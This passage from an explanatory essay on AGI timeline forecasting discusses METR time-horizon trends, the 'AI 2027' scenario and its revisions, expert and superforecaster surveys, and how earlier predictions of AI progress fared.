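If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-year horizon in about mid-2028, and at the original seven months, in early 2030. A forecaster who reasons this way assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. People who argued from emergence in 2022 claimed almost the reverse, that larger models would gain abilities nobody could foresee from the smaller ones.

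Sudden gains on individual tasks are compatible with smooth growth in METR's time horizon. A model may go from failing a particular task every time to succeeding every time, as GPT-5's mixed record suggests. But METR averages over more than a hundred tasks of different lengths. If models start succeeding at a few more of them each month, the horizon grows smoothly even if each gain is abrupt. Forecasters who use the horizon therefore do not have to know which task models will succeed at next, or take a side in the dispute over sharp jumps.

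In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had earlier seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by the time of his post. Instead he saw progress somewhat above the historical rate and no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The lack of jumps should have disappointed anyone who expected AGI soon because of emergence, but forecasts that extended the measured trend did not depend on them.

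Progress could still surprise forecasters, though. Many people who expect AGI soon also expect the trend to steepen once AI speeds up AI research. If each doubling took only 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. After five or six doublings, this curve would be only about four months ahead of the steady one, so the two are hard to distinguish using the data so far.

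The earlier argument about metrics also applies to these forecasts. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that there is no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for heat. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the chosen measure, such as task length or a benchmark score. This is a fair objection to calling progress exponential in general, but a weaker one to using task length to forecast task length. A forecaster still has to decide what task length corresponds to AGI, and METR itself is cautious about this. Tasks that take people months usually require working with others, while METR's are self-contained, and reasonable people could extend the set of tasks in ways that produce quite different trends.

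The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts using the graph to claim that AGI is close and worried people using it as proof that catastrophe is approaching. The graph does not measure how close AGI or catastrophe is, or how many jobs AI could replace.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which a leading company automates its own research. In the scenario, AI takes over the company's coding in March 2027 and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues described the course of events they thought most likely, which is different from a median forecast. A person can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year and still put the chance that it arrives by then well below one half.

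The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times, both earlier and later. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The last column gives the median forecast of Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors.

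| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

In April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the earlier dates mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Neither sudden abilities nor hallucination was among their main reasons.

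By August the group was less satisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was currently 2, that it needed to reach 20, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

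The date this calculation gives depends heavily on the first number. In an experiment, METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it believed was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. The August forecasts were therefore wide, with Lifland putting a 10% chance on the Automated Coder arriving after October 2070.

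METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report's main conclusion was that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to most definitions of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

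The forecast had changed remarkably in under three months. The forecasters had converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, and even under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the chance of that happening so soon had been below 4%. Extending recent progress in a straight line also gave a date in 2027, so the new forecast does not depend on a runaway process. But it relies heavily on one report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of material that METR itself thought could be interpreted in several ways.

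### Researchers and forecasters who expect AGI later

Many specialists disagree with the premise that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Doubts about scale had been just as common among language researchers in 2022, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 had evidently not removed them.

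Respondents were not asked for a date. A respondent could believe both that scaling is a dead end and that somebody will find the missing method by 2030, as Bengio nearly believed in 2023. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Companies had been selling models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length for only a few months, and much of the progress since then has come from that training.

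The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when they expect AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

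The institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists, not when it would first exist. It asked for the probability that they will agree before 2100, and then for the year in which they would agree if they do. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

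The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a roughly 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. This is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical work. The wording may be part of the reason. Panelists might take years to agree that a system had met the definition, especially since it covers every office occupation and someone would have to test the system on each. The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027, because the first depends on agreement among a panel and the second on a company's choice of researchers.

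Over the previous nine months, the same panelists had come to expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters who answered both times raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Like the signatures on the open letters of 2023, this response expresses an opinion about what to do, which is compatible with many different timelines.

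### How earlier forecasts turned out

No one can yet score forecasts of AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. People can, however, score smaller predictions about progress towards it. In October 2026 Todd compared several of these, including his own, with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
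|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. The expert panel's forecasts also look slow. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast was an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours less than half a year later.

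Todd attributed some of his mistakes to not appreciating that a rise in score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. OpenAI had used the same idea when it predicted GPT-4's programming results from the logarithm of smaller models' pass rates. A forecaster who ignores it will see almost no progress for a long time and then an apparent jump.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. He had himself given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to make new discoveries.

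Some forecasts were accurate or slightly too high. Epoch AI scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the result on one programming benchmark, but underestimated the leading companies' annual revenue, which reached $30.4 billion instead of the $16 billion they expected. Many people also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd counts that view as correct.

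Half of those 421 people expected HLMI by 2030. They predicted benchmark scores about as well as the other half did, with no statistically significant difference. This makes it hard to judge whose AGI timeline to trust from their record on benchmarks. Some people with long timelines expect scores to rise just as quickly, but consider them a weaker guide to what AI can do in a real workplace.

### Whether the trend extends to research

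METR's update of November 2026 gives that view some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks that require judgment and whose answers no program can check. The models did not design any new tests of AI that METR's staff considered useful when asked to do so. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

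Training methods may explain the difference. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. This matters for the AI Futures Project's forecast, because a company will need human researchers until AI can make such choices well.

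A high score on METR's RE-Bench, a test built to measure the automation of AI research, does not mean that AI can do a researcher's job. The test consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 1.13. But Epoch AI points out that the problems are tidy and come with good feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

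Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work with those that forecasters infer from benchmarks. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap probably comes from how the tasks are timed, since an employee who knows a project needs less time than METR's contractors. If the gap were constant, it would mean only a delay, which is about 18 months for a factor of 33 at a doubling time of 3.6 months. More seriously, Naam found that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would make the delay longer every year.

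METR's report on faster progress covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic. If so, a forecast that applies METR's estimate to the whole industry will give dates that are too early for those two companies, but the first company to automate its research could still do so by the forecast date.
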